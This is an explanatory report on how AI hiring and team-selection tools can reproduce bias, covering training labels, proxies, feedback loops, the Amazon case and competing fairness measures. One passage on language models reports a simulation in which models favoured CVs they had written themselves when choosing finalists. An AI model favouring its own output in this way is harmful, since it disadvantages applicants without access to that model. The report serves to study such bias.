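# Bias in AI hiring and team-selection tools, and whether their recommendations increase diversity

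## What do hiring and team-selection tools do, and what would it mean for them to be biased?

AI hiring tools are programs that help employers find, assess and rank job candidates. A smaller set of related tools helps managers, teachers or workers decide who should join a team. Vendors often market hiring tools as a remedy for human prejudice, and some employers hope the tools will make their workforce more diverse. Critics reply that a program built on past decisions can repeat any unfairness in them. Who is right depends on the tool, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, and the meaning of "biased", a word people use for several different complaints.

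### From advertisement to offer

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide recruitment into five stages: designing the job, sourcing (finding candidates), screening, interviewing and making the offer. They interviewed 22 US recruiters and catalogued the features of common recruiting software. They found AI features in every stage except the offer.

When a financial analyst looks for a new job, a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that generates text) may have drafted the job description, interview questions and scoring rubric before she hears of the vacancy.

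When an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement, even if the employer expresses no preference. The campaign group Global Witness posted real UK job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the one for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. Some of that gap could reflect who is qualified for each job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tried to isolate the skew that qualifications could not justify, using real job advertisements on two platforms, and found a significant skew by sex on Facebook but none on LinkedIn.

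Employers can also search for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe the system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender has shown them a list of candidates before they start searching. Its model predicts how well a CV matches a job posting from the text of both. Jobindex does not know whom its clients eventually hire. It trained the model on candidates' feedback about whether they liked the jobs suggested to them, so a high score is partly a prediction of the candidate's interest. Other products use the same term, "match score", for something else. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that it can refer to whether a person meets the requirements, would reply to a message, or deserves an interview.

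Once the analyst applies, her CV goes into an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to store applications and move them through the hiring stages. The crudest screening tool in it is a filter. A recruiter sets a rule, such as "has a college degree" or "no gap in employment", and the system drops everyone who fails it. More elaborate tools learn from past records. For *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built one from a Fortune 500 company's files. It predicts whether an applicant, if interviewed, would get an offer and accept it. Recruiters can also give the CV to a language model. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between the CV and the job description. Another screens applicants with an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own. The agent approves 15% of applicants, and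 the recruiter moves them on to interview "almost blindly".

Some employers also have applicants take a test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used by pymetrics, a vendor whose clients sent applicants to play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games from how random people in its database played them. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those who scored above 0.5 were recommended. On average, 58.2% of applicants for a position were recommended. The employer then chose whom to interview, but with about 2,400 applications per position, nobody was likely to look at the 41.8% who weren't recommended.

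Interview software can transcribe and summarise a candidate's answers, and some products also score them. One recruiter, who puts the AI summary into the candidate's file for the hiring manager, told Surati and colleagues that people very rarely go back to the transcript.

The hiring manager receives a shortlist of candidates from a tool or recruiter and makes the offer. Most of the 22 recruiters took this as proof that humans remain in charge. Surati and colleagues reasonably doubt this, because by then software may have chosen who saw the advertisement, which applicants stayed under consideration and which parts of the interview the manager reads. But research interviews about people's own habits can't show how often the software changes who gets the job.

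### How many employers use them

Estimates of adoption range from about a quarter of employers to nearly all of them because they count different things. SHRM, the US professional association for human resources (HR), surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the HR professionals surveyed, 39% said their HR function used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, the share using AI somewhere in HR was 60%. Most of the uses are routine, such as extracting data from CVs, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share of employers whose AI judges candidates is probably below 27%. The figures are also rough, because SHRM did not weight its sample and gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

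*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) surveyed 1,725 people, of whom 36.3% used AI for HR purposes at least weekly and 26.2% never did.

The common claim that over 90% of employers use hiring algorithms goes back to *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany. It found that 94% used recruiting software to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs, and 92% for high-skill jobs. That includes software that filters applicants by simple rules about degrees or employment gaps, which involve no machine learning. Bommasani and colleagues cite the survey for the statement that over 90% of US employers rely on "hiring algorithms", which holds only if a keyword filter counts as an algorithm. Simple rules can still do harm, and 88% of employers in the survey agreed that their process rejects qualified high-skill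 candidates who don't match the exact criteria in the job description.

### Choosing a member for a group

Team-selection tools often choose among people already in an organisation or classroom. *A Taxonomy of Team-Assembly Systems* (Gómez-Zará, DeChurch and Contractor, 2020) reviews 126 studies of such systems and sorts the systems by how much control users have and how many users take part. In self-assembled teams, people use the system to find each other and organise themselves. In staffed teams, one person, such as a project manager, sets the criteria and the system simulates possible teams. In optimised teams, the system assigns people by applying fixed criteria to everyone. In augmented teams, the system suggests possible teammates and users decide whom to approach.

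Filling a job means comparing each applicant with a description of the work. In principle every applicant gets a score and the highest score wins. That procedure breaks down for a group, because what a person adds depends on who else is in it. Write *V*(*T*) for how well a team *T* would do its task. The case for adding person *i* is then the difference

*V*(*T* with *i*) − *V*(*T*),

which may be large for one team and close to zero for another that already has somebody with the same skills. This is one reason why a team of star performers can disappoint. The search is also far bigger. Thirty applicants for one job need thirty scores, while thirty colleagues can form 142,506 different teams of five.

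Gómez-Zará and colleagues write that a team builder has to weigh past collaboration, compatible personalities and leadership, as well as skills and diversity. People who choose their own teammates tend to pick others who resemble them or whom they already know, which sociologists call homophily, and this makes teams less diverse. A team-selection tool can take diversity as an explicit goal because it evaluates whole groups, whereas a tool that scores one applicant at a time has no group whose diversity it could compute.

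### Three different complaints

Calling a tool biased can mean that it treats people differently because of a protected attribute (one on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability). American law calls this disparate treatment. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged disparate treatment in a 2019 case against an adult retail chain, after employees at two stores told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. A CV-scoring model would also be treating people differently because of sex if changing only the name on a CV from a man's to a woman's lowered the score.

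A complaint may instead concern results, because a rule that never mentions sex can still pass far fewer women than men. If the employer cannot justify the rule, this is legally disparate impact. In another 2019 case, the EEOC alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had this effect on women. The employment-gap filter is a plausible software example, because it catches people who stopped work to look after children. The usual evidence is a comparison of selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that a procedure passes to the next stage. A markedly lower rate for a protected group is called adverse impact, whatever the intent. Under a US guideline, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign.

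The same system can be accused of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. According to Brookings, a court in Washington, D.C. let a civil rights group pursue Meta on both grounds over the same advertisement delivery. European law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. In 2025, the Dutch human rights institute and the French rights watchdog both found indirect discrimination in Facebook's job advertisements, according to Reuters and the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira. Meta rejects the French ruling.

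The remaining complaint is that a tool leaves an organisation less diverse. This does not follow from either of the others. Suppose that women make up 30% of a firm's staff, and that 160 men and 40 women apply for jobs there. A tool that ignores sex passes 10% of each group, 16 men and 4 women. The selection rates are equal, but only 20% of the shortlist are women, so if the firm hires from it in proportion, the share of women on the staff will fall. Now suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and a second tool passes 14 men and 10 women. The women's selection rate is 71% of the men's, which is below four-fifths. But women are 42% of this shortlist, so hiring from it in proportion makes the firm more diverse, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool had increased diversity.

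Last year's workforce is a poor baseline for the comparison in that advertisement, because the mix of applicants may have changed since then. To credit or blame a tool, one has to know whom the firm would have chosen from the same applicants without it.

Diversity here means who is present, and inclusion means whether those people are heard, stay and advance. If three of ten engineers on a team are women, that describes its diversity. Its inclusion depends on whether colleagues take up the women's objections in design meetings, whether the women are still there in two years, and whether they are promoted as often as the other seven. An employer could use a hiring tool to add a fourth woman, raising the team's diversity, while two of the four were preparing to leave. Because employers use these tools before anyone starts the job, they cannot learn much about inclusion from a score or a shortlist.

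### The people whom the tools replace or assist

Human screeners are not a neutral baseline either. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At the company whose records they analysed, screeners' preferences were almost unrelated to which of the interviewed candidates the firm hired.

The largest measurement of employers' bias comes from a correspondence audit, a test that submits matched applications differing only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black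 name and one with a distinctively white name. Software randomly assigned work histories and other details, so on average the two groups differed only in their names. The researchers counted how many applicants heard from the employer within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. Earlier audits usually found bigger proportional gaps, and one review of US studies found a white advantage of 36%. The proportional gap here is smaller partly because these applicants got so many replies overall, and perhaps also because very large firms discriminate less.

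The racial gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. A follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), graded 97 large firms from one star to three and again found wide differences in contact gaps between the grades. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because the firms that favoured men roughly offset those that favoured women.

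The audit covers only first contact for entry-level jobs, so it would miss bias at the interview or offer stage. It also does not record whether a person or a program rejected an application. However, Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran a firm's hiring website, which suggests that screening software does not explain why some firms discriminate so much more than others. Firms that contacted applicants from a central office had much smaller gaps, so the way a company organises its recruiting may matter more. Because gaps differ between firms, there is no single human baseline for judging an AI tool. A tool with a one-point racial gap would be an improvement at many of the 23 companies, but would make things worse at a firm whose recruiters had almost no gap.

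## How do past inequalities get from training data into recommendations?

When a firm's recruiters contact white applicants more often than equally qualified Black applicants, a screening model that a vendor trains on the firm's contact records can repeat the gap in its scores. The usual phrase for this, "bias in, bias out", is often accurate, but past inequality can reach a recommendation by several routes, which need different checks. One of them can tilt a model towards the group that recruiters used to reject.

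### The outcome a model learns to predict

A model that learns from past cases needs a training label, which is the outcome it learns to predict. Employers would like the label to be job performance, but they seldom have the data. At the Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied, only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Every firm does know what its recruiters decided, so a common approach is to use the interview decision as the label. A model trained that way predicts whom recruiters would choose, which is a good guide to ability only if the recruiters judged ability well.

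Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 equally able applicants, 800 men and 200 women. Its recruiters invited 30% of the men and 20% of the women to interview, or 240 men and 40 women, so women were 14.3% of those invited. A model trained on these records with sex as its only input will learn an invitation rate of 30% for men and 20% for women. If the firm then uses the model to rank a similar pool, every man will score higher than every woman, so the top 280 will all be men, even though the recruiters had invited some women.

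Some developers instead predict whether an applicant was hired, and count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. This also treats the recruiter's rejection as evidence about the applicant. Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, for both kinds of label, the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the worse the model's scores for that group.

The usual accuracy test will not reveal a biased label, because a model that copies prejudiced recruiters exactly gets a perfect score. The employer needs a measure that the recruiters did not influence, such as a work sample that assessors grade without knowing who produced it. If the women the recruiters rejected do as well on it as the men they invited, the label is biased.

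Li and colleagues trained their model to predict which interviewed applicants would receive and accept an offer. This label leaves out the CV screener's decision, but it still depends on the firm's interviewers, who decide who gets an offer. Applied to the firm's later applicants, the model would have raised women's share of interviewees from 34% to 41% but cut the Black and Hispanic share from 9.4% to 4.2%.

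### Outcomes that nobody observed

A label like this one exists only for people who got an interview, about 5% of applicants at that firm. The firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

The effect can run against intuition. In Rambachan and Roth's model, a hiring manager sees an applicant's CV and also something that never enters the data, such as how the interview went. The manager hires anyone whose expected productivity is at least *c*, but demands *c* + *τ* from Black applicants, where *τ* measures the prejudice. Among the Black applicants with a given CV whom the manager hires, average productivity is then

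*μ* + E[*u* | *u* ≥ *c* + *τ* − *μ*].

Here *μ* is the average for all Black applicants with that CV, and *u* is how far the manager's extra information moves one applicant's estimate above or below that average. When *τ* is larger, the manager hires only applicants with a higher *u*, so the second term grows. A model trained on employees' productivity will therefore score Black applicants more favourably the more the manager discriminated. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

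A model trained on a prejudiced manager's hires can repeat or reverse his bias, depending on how he discriminates. If he holds women to a higher standard than men, the women he hires will tend to do better than their CVs suggest, and the model may score later female applicants higher. This is called bias reversal. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they had below-average interviews. The women he hires will do worse than their CVs suggest, and a model will score later female applicants lower. The training data look much the same in both cases because they include neither the interviews nor the manager's motive. Bias reversal also requires an unbiased measure of productivity, which a firm does not have if the prejudiced manager writes the performance reviews.

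The most direct way to check whether selective labels distort a model is to let a random sample of applicants past the screening stage and see how they do. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, recommended this to employers in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. Li and colleagues used an easier check. Their firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners had been acting on useful information that was missing from the data, the applicants whom strict screeners passed should have done better than those whom lenient screeners passed. They did not, so selective labels probably did little to distort the model at this firm.

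### Groups with few examples

A model's estimates are less reliable for groups that seldom appear in its data. The firm that Li and colleagues studied hired about 0.6% of 88,666 applicants, and under 5% of those hires were Black or Hispanic, so the data included fewer than 30 successful Black or Hispanic applicants. A model trained on so few examples mostly applies patterns learned from everyone else, which may not fit. For example, in one of the study's models, attending a highly ranked university raised the predicted chances of Asian applicants less than those of other groups.

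The most common explanation, that disadvantaged groups are underrepresented in the training data, may be overrated. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data from seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. They deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group, relabeled some of its good outcomes as bad, and varied how easily a model could infer group membership from other features. Deleting people did less harm than the literature usually assumes, while false labels could do far more when the model could also infer group membership. A likely reason is that if the same qualifications predict success in both groups, a model can learn the rule from men and apply it to women, but a model trained on false labels learns the wrong rule. None of the seven datasets records hiring decisions,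 and the tests treat the original labels as correct, so the causes may rank differently in recruitment.

To detect this problem, an employer can compare the model's error rates across groups, but the comparison will be too noisy to support firm conclusions if a group has fewer than 30 hires.

### Proxies

Deleting sex from the data may not remove the bias at the firm with 1,000 applicants, because half of the women, and none of the men, list a women's college on their CV. The college is a proxy, a feature that is not a protected attribute but is correlated with one, so a model can use it instead.

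A model whose only input is whether an applicant lists a women's college can widen the gap between men and women. Recruiters invited 20 of the 100 applicants who list one (20%), and 260 (240 men and 20 women) of the 900 who do not (28.9%), so the model ranks the 900 first. If the firm draws its 280 invitations at random from them, women will on average be 11.1% of the shortlist, down from 14.3% under the recruiters. Women's selection rate falls from two-thirds of men's to half, even though the model has no data on sex.

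The ranking causes this. If the firm had invited people at random with the probabilities the model learned, 20% and 28.9%, women would have made up 17.5% of the invitations, a larger share than under the recruiters. Half of the women look the same as the men in these data, which weakens the bias the model can learn. Inviting only people from the top group then more than cancels out that effect.

Real CVs contain many weak proxies. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), researchers removed names, gendered words and hobbies from CVs, then trained models to predict the applicant's gender from what was left. Given one man and one woman, a simple word-count model could tell which was which 75% of the time and a more advanced model 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers could hide some of this information without making the screening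 model perform worse, but hiding all of it made the model useless.

Some of the clues are ones no human editor would think to delete. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs that language models had written and the researchers had then anonymised and made gender-neutral. Gender was still easy to recover, though ethnicity was not. One of the most consistent signs of a woman's CV was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist. Other clues are obvious to a person but hard to remove without also removing the applicant's experience. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) signalled Tamil women in anonymised CVs with details such as speaking Tamil, classical Indian dance and volunteering at a temple.

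Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulated thousands of recruitments, each with five candidates, to see when anonymising helps. Models trained on unbiased decisions picked the best candidate about 97% of the time. Training on biased decisions reduced this to about 55% in the worst cases, and sophisticated models were no more robust than simple logistic regression. Removing the protected attribute helped a good deal when other features were only weakly correlated with it, but hardly at all when the correlation was strong. This is because logistic regression mostly ignored the correlated features when the protected attribute was in the data, but gave weight to them once it was removed.

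An auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the features the screening tool uses. If the second model succeeds, those features contain information about the attribute, but the tool may not use it. To test whether it does, the auditor has to change the suspect feature, leave the rest of the CV alone and see whether the score changes.

### Copying the current staff

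Some vendors, such as pymetrics, train a model on a client's "successful" employees instead of its past applicants. The model picks up whatever distinguishes those employees, including their skills, where the firm used to recruit and whom its managers liked. Li and colleagues cite a press report about a CV-screening model whose two most favoured features were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

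Hiring tools that don't use CVs may still reproduce past inequalities. Bana told Smith that some of the behaviour measured by the pymetrics games may act as a proxy for race, though she called this a guess and said the study has no causal evidence. She gave the example of a balloon-popping game that measures applicants' appetite for risk, which may differ in people who have been poor.

Employers can check whether the traits the model scores highly also distinguish strong performers from weak ones in the same job. If those traits only distinguish employees from non-employees, the model has learned to predict who was hired.

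### What happened at Amazon

The best-known case of a biased screening model comes from a single news story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. They told Reuters that a team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat these particular terms neutrally, but could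 not be sure that they would not penalise women through other terms.

Later accounts simplify Dastin's story or add to it. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says Amazon trained the tool on past hiring decisions, used it to select candidates until 2017, and dropped it because the bias could not be ruled out. Dastin described the training data as CVs and did not say what label the team used. According to his sources, Amazon disbanded the team because executives had lost hope in the project, and the tool's results were close to random, with unqualified people recommended for all sorts of jobs. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* adds that few Amazon engineers had presumably attended the two colleges, which is a reasonable inference but does not appear in Dastin's story.

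It is unclear whether the tool affected anyone's chances. Rishi Bommasani, another of the pymetrics researchers, told Smith that Amazon "almost deployed" it. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. No one outside the company can say how the bias arose. If the models were trained to predict recruiters' decisions, they may have learned the recruiters' prejudice. If they instead scored candidates by their resemblance to past applicants, the word "women's" could have counted against a CV because it was rare.

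### When a tool's choices become its next training data

Suppose the firm with 1,000 applicants follows its model and retrains it on the results next year. Nobody from a women's college was invited, so the model now learns an invitation rate of 0% for them and 31.1% for everyone else. The gap has grown from 9 percentage points to 31, although no recruiter made a new prejudiced decision. Changing the label to interview performance would not help, because none of these women were interviewed.

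Such a loop could form in deployed systems. Jobindex's Danish recommender, which Kaya and Bogers studied, can learn only from people whom recruiters contact, and over 27 months 71% of those people did not reply. The recruiters do not see names, photos or gender, which limits one source of bias. But if Jobindex retrains the model on replies from people the model recommended, the model will keep learning most about the kinds of candidate it already tends to recommend.

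Li and colleagues simulated how slowly a hiring model adjusts when a group's applicants improve. They altered their data so that Black applicants became steadily better during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. A standard model, retrained after every 100 applicants, eventually adjusted, but it took much longer than a model designed to try out less familiar candidates because it had been selecting so few Black applicants to learn from.

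The loop can also change who applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a version in which selection decisions affect the next round of applications, and one group may disappear from the pool. The loop can form without software. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a hiring committee that prefers people like its members and adds each person it hires.

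Routine testing can miss a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that the same one-sided feedback often ends up in the test data. A better check is to score the same set of applicants with each new version of the model and see whether any group's scores drift downwards. The random sample that Bana recommends would also supply outcomes for people the tool would have rejected.

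### Why language models are different

When a recruiter pastes a CV into a chatbot, the firm's own hiring record does not affect the score. The model's associations, such as the one between nursing and women, come from the general text its developer first trained it on. The developer then trains it further on examples of desired behaviour, partly to reduce bias. This second stage may weaken an association, leave it unchanged or overcorrect. An employer therefore cannot tell from a history of favouring men whether a language model will favour men, favour women or treat them alike.

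No theory yet predicts a model's biases from its training data, according to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training. Developers therefore measure the biases after training and correct them by trial and error. The practical way for an employer to check a model for bias is to run a correspondence audit on it.

Language models can also have preferences with no precedent in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a simulation in which three models from 2024 each chose four finalists from ten CVs. An unbiased model would on average have picked two written by people and two written by the model itself, but the models systematically favoured their own writing. This would disadvantage applicants who lack access to the model an employer uses.

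Bias can also enter through the older routes if a vendor trains a language model further on an employer's past decisions. The biases in those decisions then add to any the model had already absorbed.

### Is balanced data enough?

Vendors and critics often suggest balanced training data as the cure, which can mean two things. The simpler, equal numbers of men and women, can leave women's share of places unchanged. Suppose the firm finds records of 600 more women, so that it has 800 of each sex, and its recruiters had treated these women the same way as the others. The invitation rate is still 20% for people who list a women's college and is now 26.7% for everyone else. The two scores are closer together but in the same order, so when the next 800 men and 200 women apply, women again get 11.1% of the places.

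The other meaning is equal past success rates, which reweighting can produce by making some records count more than others during training. Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of sex and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Here an invited woman's record counts 1.4 times, a rejected woman's 0.9, an invited man's 0.93 and a rejected man's 1.03. The weighted invitation rate is then 28% whether or not applicants attended a women's college, and the model no longer ranks either group higher.

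That is the right answer only because the women in this example are assumed to be as able as the men. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated the opposite case, in which the labels are accurate and the groups really do differ. Reweighting still made the results look fairer, but partly by making the model miss more true cases in the group that had more of them. When that group was a minority, the share of its true cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, while overall accuracy barely changed. In hiring, a missed case would be a qualified person whom the model rejects. An employer therefore has to know why past success rates differed before equalising them, and cannot learn this from the training data.

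| Route | What balancing does |
|---|---|
| Biased labels | Equal numbers leave the bias in place. Equal success rates remove the average gap, but do not show which women the recruiters wrongly rejected. |
| Selective labels | Stays open. Neither method supplies outcomes for people the firm turned away. |
| Too few examples | Closes if the extra records describe new people. Giving the same few people more weight adds no information. |
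| Proxies | The proxy stays in the data. Equal success rates can stop it from predicting the label. |
| Copying current staff | Equal numbers of men and women on the staff sample help, but the women in it are still the ones whom the firm chose. |
| Feedback | Reopens as soon as the tool's own choices enter the data. |

Experiments with real data also show partial gains from balancing. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru and Sinshaw (2025) trained models to recognise gender in photographs, using the two most balanced of five common datasets. Both models still made more mistakes on women's faces. Bahiru and Sinshaw then built a dataset with equal shares for 189 combinations of age, race and gender, a sensible step when the problem is too few examples. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) found that image models trained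 on balanced data still encoded the attribute that the researchers had balanced.

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test to hiring in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*. They trained two early language models to identify people's occupations from short biographies, once with the original mix of men and women in each occupation and once with equal numbers. They then measured how differently the models classified men and women who had the same true occupation. Balancing cut the average gap from 0.42 to 0.13. Some of the remaining gap may come from the general text the models were first trained on, which balancing the biographies does not change. Leteno and colleagues also point out that an employer who wants to balance sex, race and other attributes at the same time has to divide the data into ever smaller groups, which cannot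 continue indefinitely.

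## How is fairness in these tools measured?

Suppose a tool passes 60% of the men who apply for a job and 40% of the women. Whether that is unfair depends on other facts, such as how many of the men and women could do the job, and whether a rejected woman would have scored higher under a man's name. Researchers have a separate measure for each of these concerns. These are the main measures for two groups, A and B. "Qualified" means that a person would actually do the job well, and P(pass given A) is the share of group A's applicants who pass.

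| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | How many of A's applicants get through? | *s*(A) = number passed from A / number applied from A |
| Impact ratio | How does A compare with the most selected group? | *s*(A) / *s*(most selected group) |
| Demographic parity | Do both groups have the same selection rate? | P(pass given A) = P(pass given B) |
| Equal selection | Are there as many people from A on the shortlist as from B? | number passed from A = number passed from B |
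| Equal opportunity | Do qualified people have the same chance in both groups? | P(pass given qualified, A) = P(pass given qualified, B) |
| Equalised odds | Do unqualified people have the same chance too? | equal opportunity, and P(pass given unqualified, A) = P(pass given unqualified, B) |
| Calibration | Are people with the same score equally likely to be qualified? | P(qualified given score *v*, A) = P(qualified given score *v*, B) = *v* |
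| Name-swap gap | Does changing only the name change the score? | average of score(CV with an A name) − score(same CV with a B name) |

### Comparing selection rates

Selection rates are the easiest to measure, because an auditor needs only each applicant's group and the tool's decision. If a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.67 (40/60), below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

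The rule comes from the US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), whose official standing is now in doubt. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Researchers still use 0.8 as a benchmark, even outside the US. Kaya and Bogers apply it to their Danish data, but only as an illustration, since a US rule of thumb may not suit the EU.

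A low ratio can also be an accident. Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, therefore count a disparity as adverse impact only if it is statistically significant as well:

*z* = (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*(A) + 1/*n*(B))]

Here *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If a tool favoured neither group, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 60% and 40% give a *z* of 0.2/0.071, or 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten men and ten women, the same rates give a *z* of 0.9, which is within that range.

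Significance tests often miss large gaps in small applicant pools. If a tool passes 10 of 15 men and 5 of 15 women, the impact ratio is only 0.5, but the difference is not statistically significant (*z* = 1.8). In very large pools, the tests flag trivial gaps. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a *z* of 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98. Requiring both a low impact ratio and a statistically significant difference excludes trivial gaps but misses serious ones at small employers.

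Another weakness of the impact ratio is that it depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. A tool that passes 99% of men and 95% of women has an impact ratio of 0.96, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

### Two kinds of balanced shortlist

Vendors who promise a balanced shortlist may mean either demographic parity or equal selection. The firm in the earlier example had 160 male and 40 female applicants, and its shortlist of 16 men and 4 women had demographic parity. Equal selection would mean shortlisting 10 of each. The selection rate would then be 25% for women and 6.25% for men, giving men an impact ratio of 0.25, far below four-fifths. The firm could meet both standards only if equal numbers of men and women applied.

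The argument for equal selection is that discrimination may already have shaped the applicant pool. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) cites studies in which women avoided applying for male-dominated jobs because they expected unfair treatment. Demographic parity stops a tool from adding to that disparity but does not correct it. Firms usually apply such policies to the shortlist because US law prohibits hiring quotas.

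Critics often object that both standards ignore qualifications. Kaya and Bogers therefore use *conditional* demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among candidates who count as qualified for the job. This is fairer to an employer whose male applicants have more relevant experience. But the result depends heavily on how "qualified" is defined. If it includes having no gap in employment, the comparison leaves out the mothers whom an employment-gap filter rejects, so the filter looks fair.

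### Who is qualified, and who gets through

Equal opportunity and equalised odds use whether each applicant is actually qualified, instead of the employer's stated criteria. Suppose a tool screens 100 people from group A, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 from group B, 20 of whom are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
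| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 80% | 80% |

This tool satisfies equal opportunity, since a qualified person has an 80% chance of passing in either group. It does not satisfy equalised odds, because an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to pass as one from the other group. Its impact ratio is 0.4, half the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule.

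The last row shows predictive parity, which means that a yes-or-no recommendation is equally reliable for both groups. Calibration applies the same idea to every score, so about 70% of the people who score 0.7 should turn out to be qualified in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why this matters in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of being qualified for one group and a 50% chance for the other, a hiring manager who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently.

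### Why the measures conflict

It would be natural to ask the vendor to fix the one row in which the groups' error rates differ. But the rows are not independent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the equation that connects them. In hiring terms it is

*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

where *b* is the base rate (the share of a group's applicants who are qualified), *t* is the share of qualified applicants who pass, *v* is the share of those passed who are qualified, and *f* is the share of unqualified applicants who pass. For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. As long as *t* and *v* are the same in both groups and *b* is not, *f* has to differ.

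To equalise the odds, the tool could pass 12 more unqualified people from group B. Then 20% of unqualified applicants would pass in both groups. But only half of the 32 people passed from group B would be qualified, compared with 80% of those passed from group A, and the impact ratio would still be 0.64. Demographic parity would require passing 50 people from group B, of whom at most 20 could be qualified.

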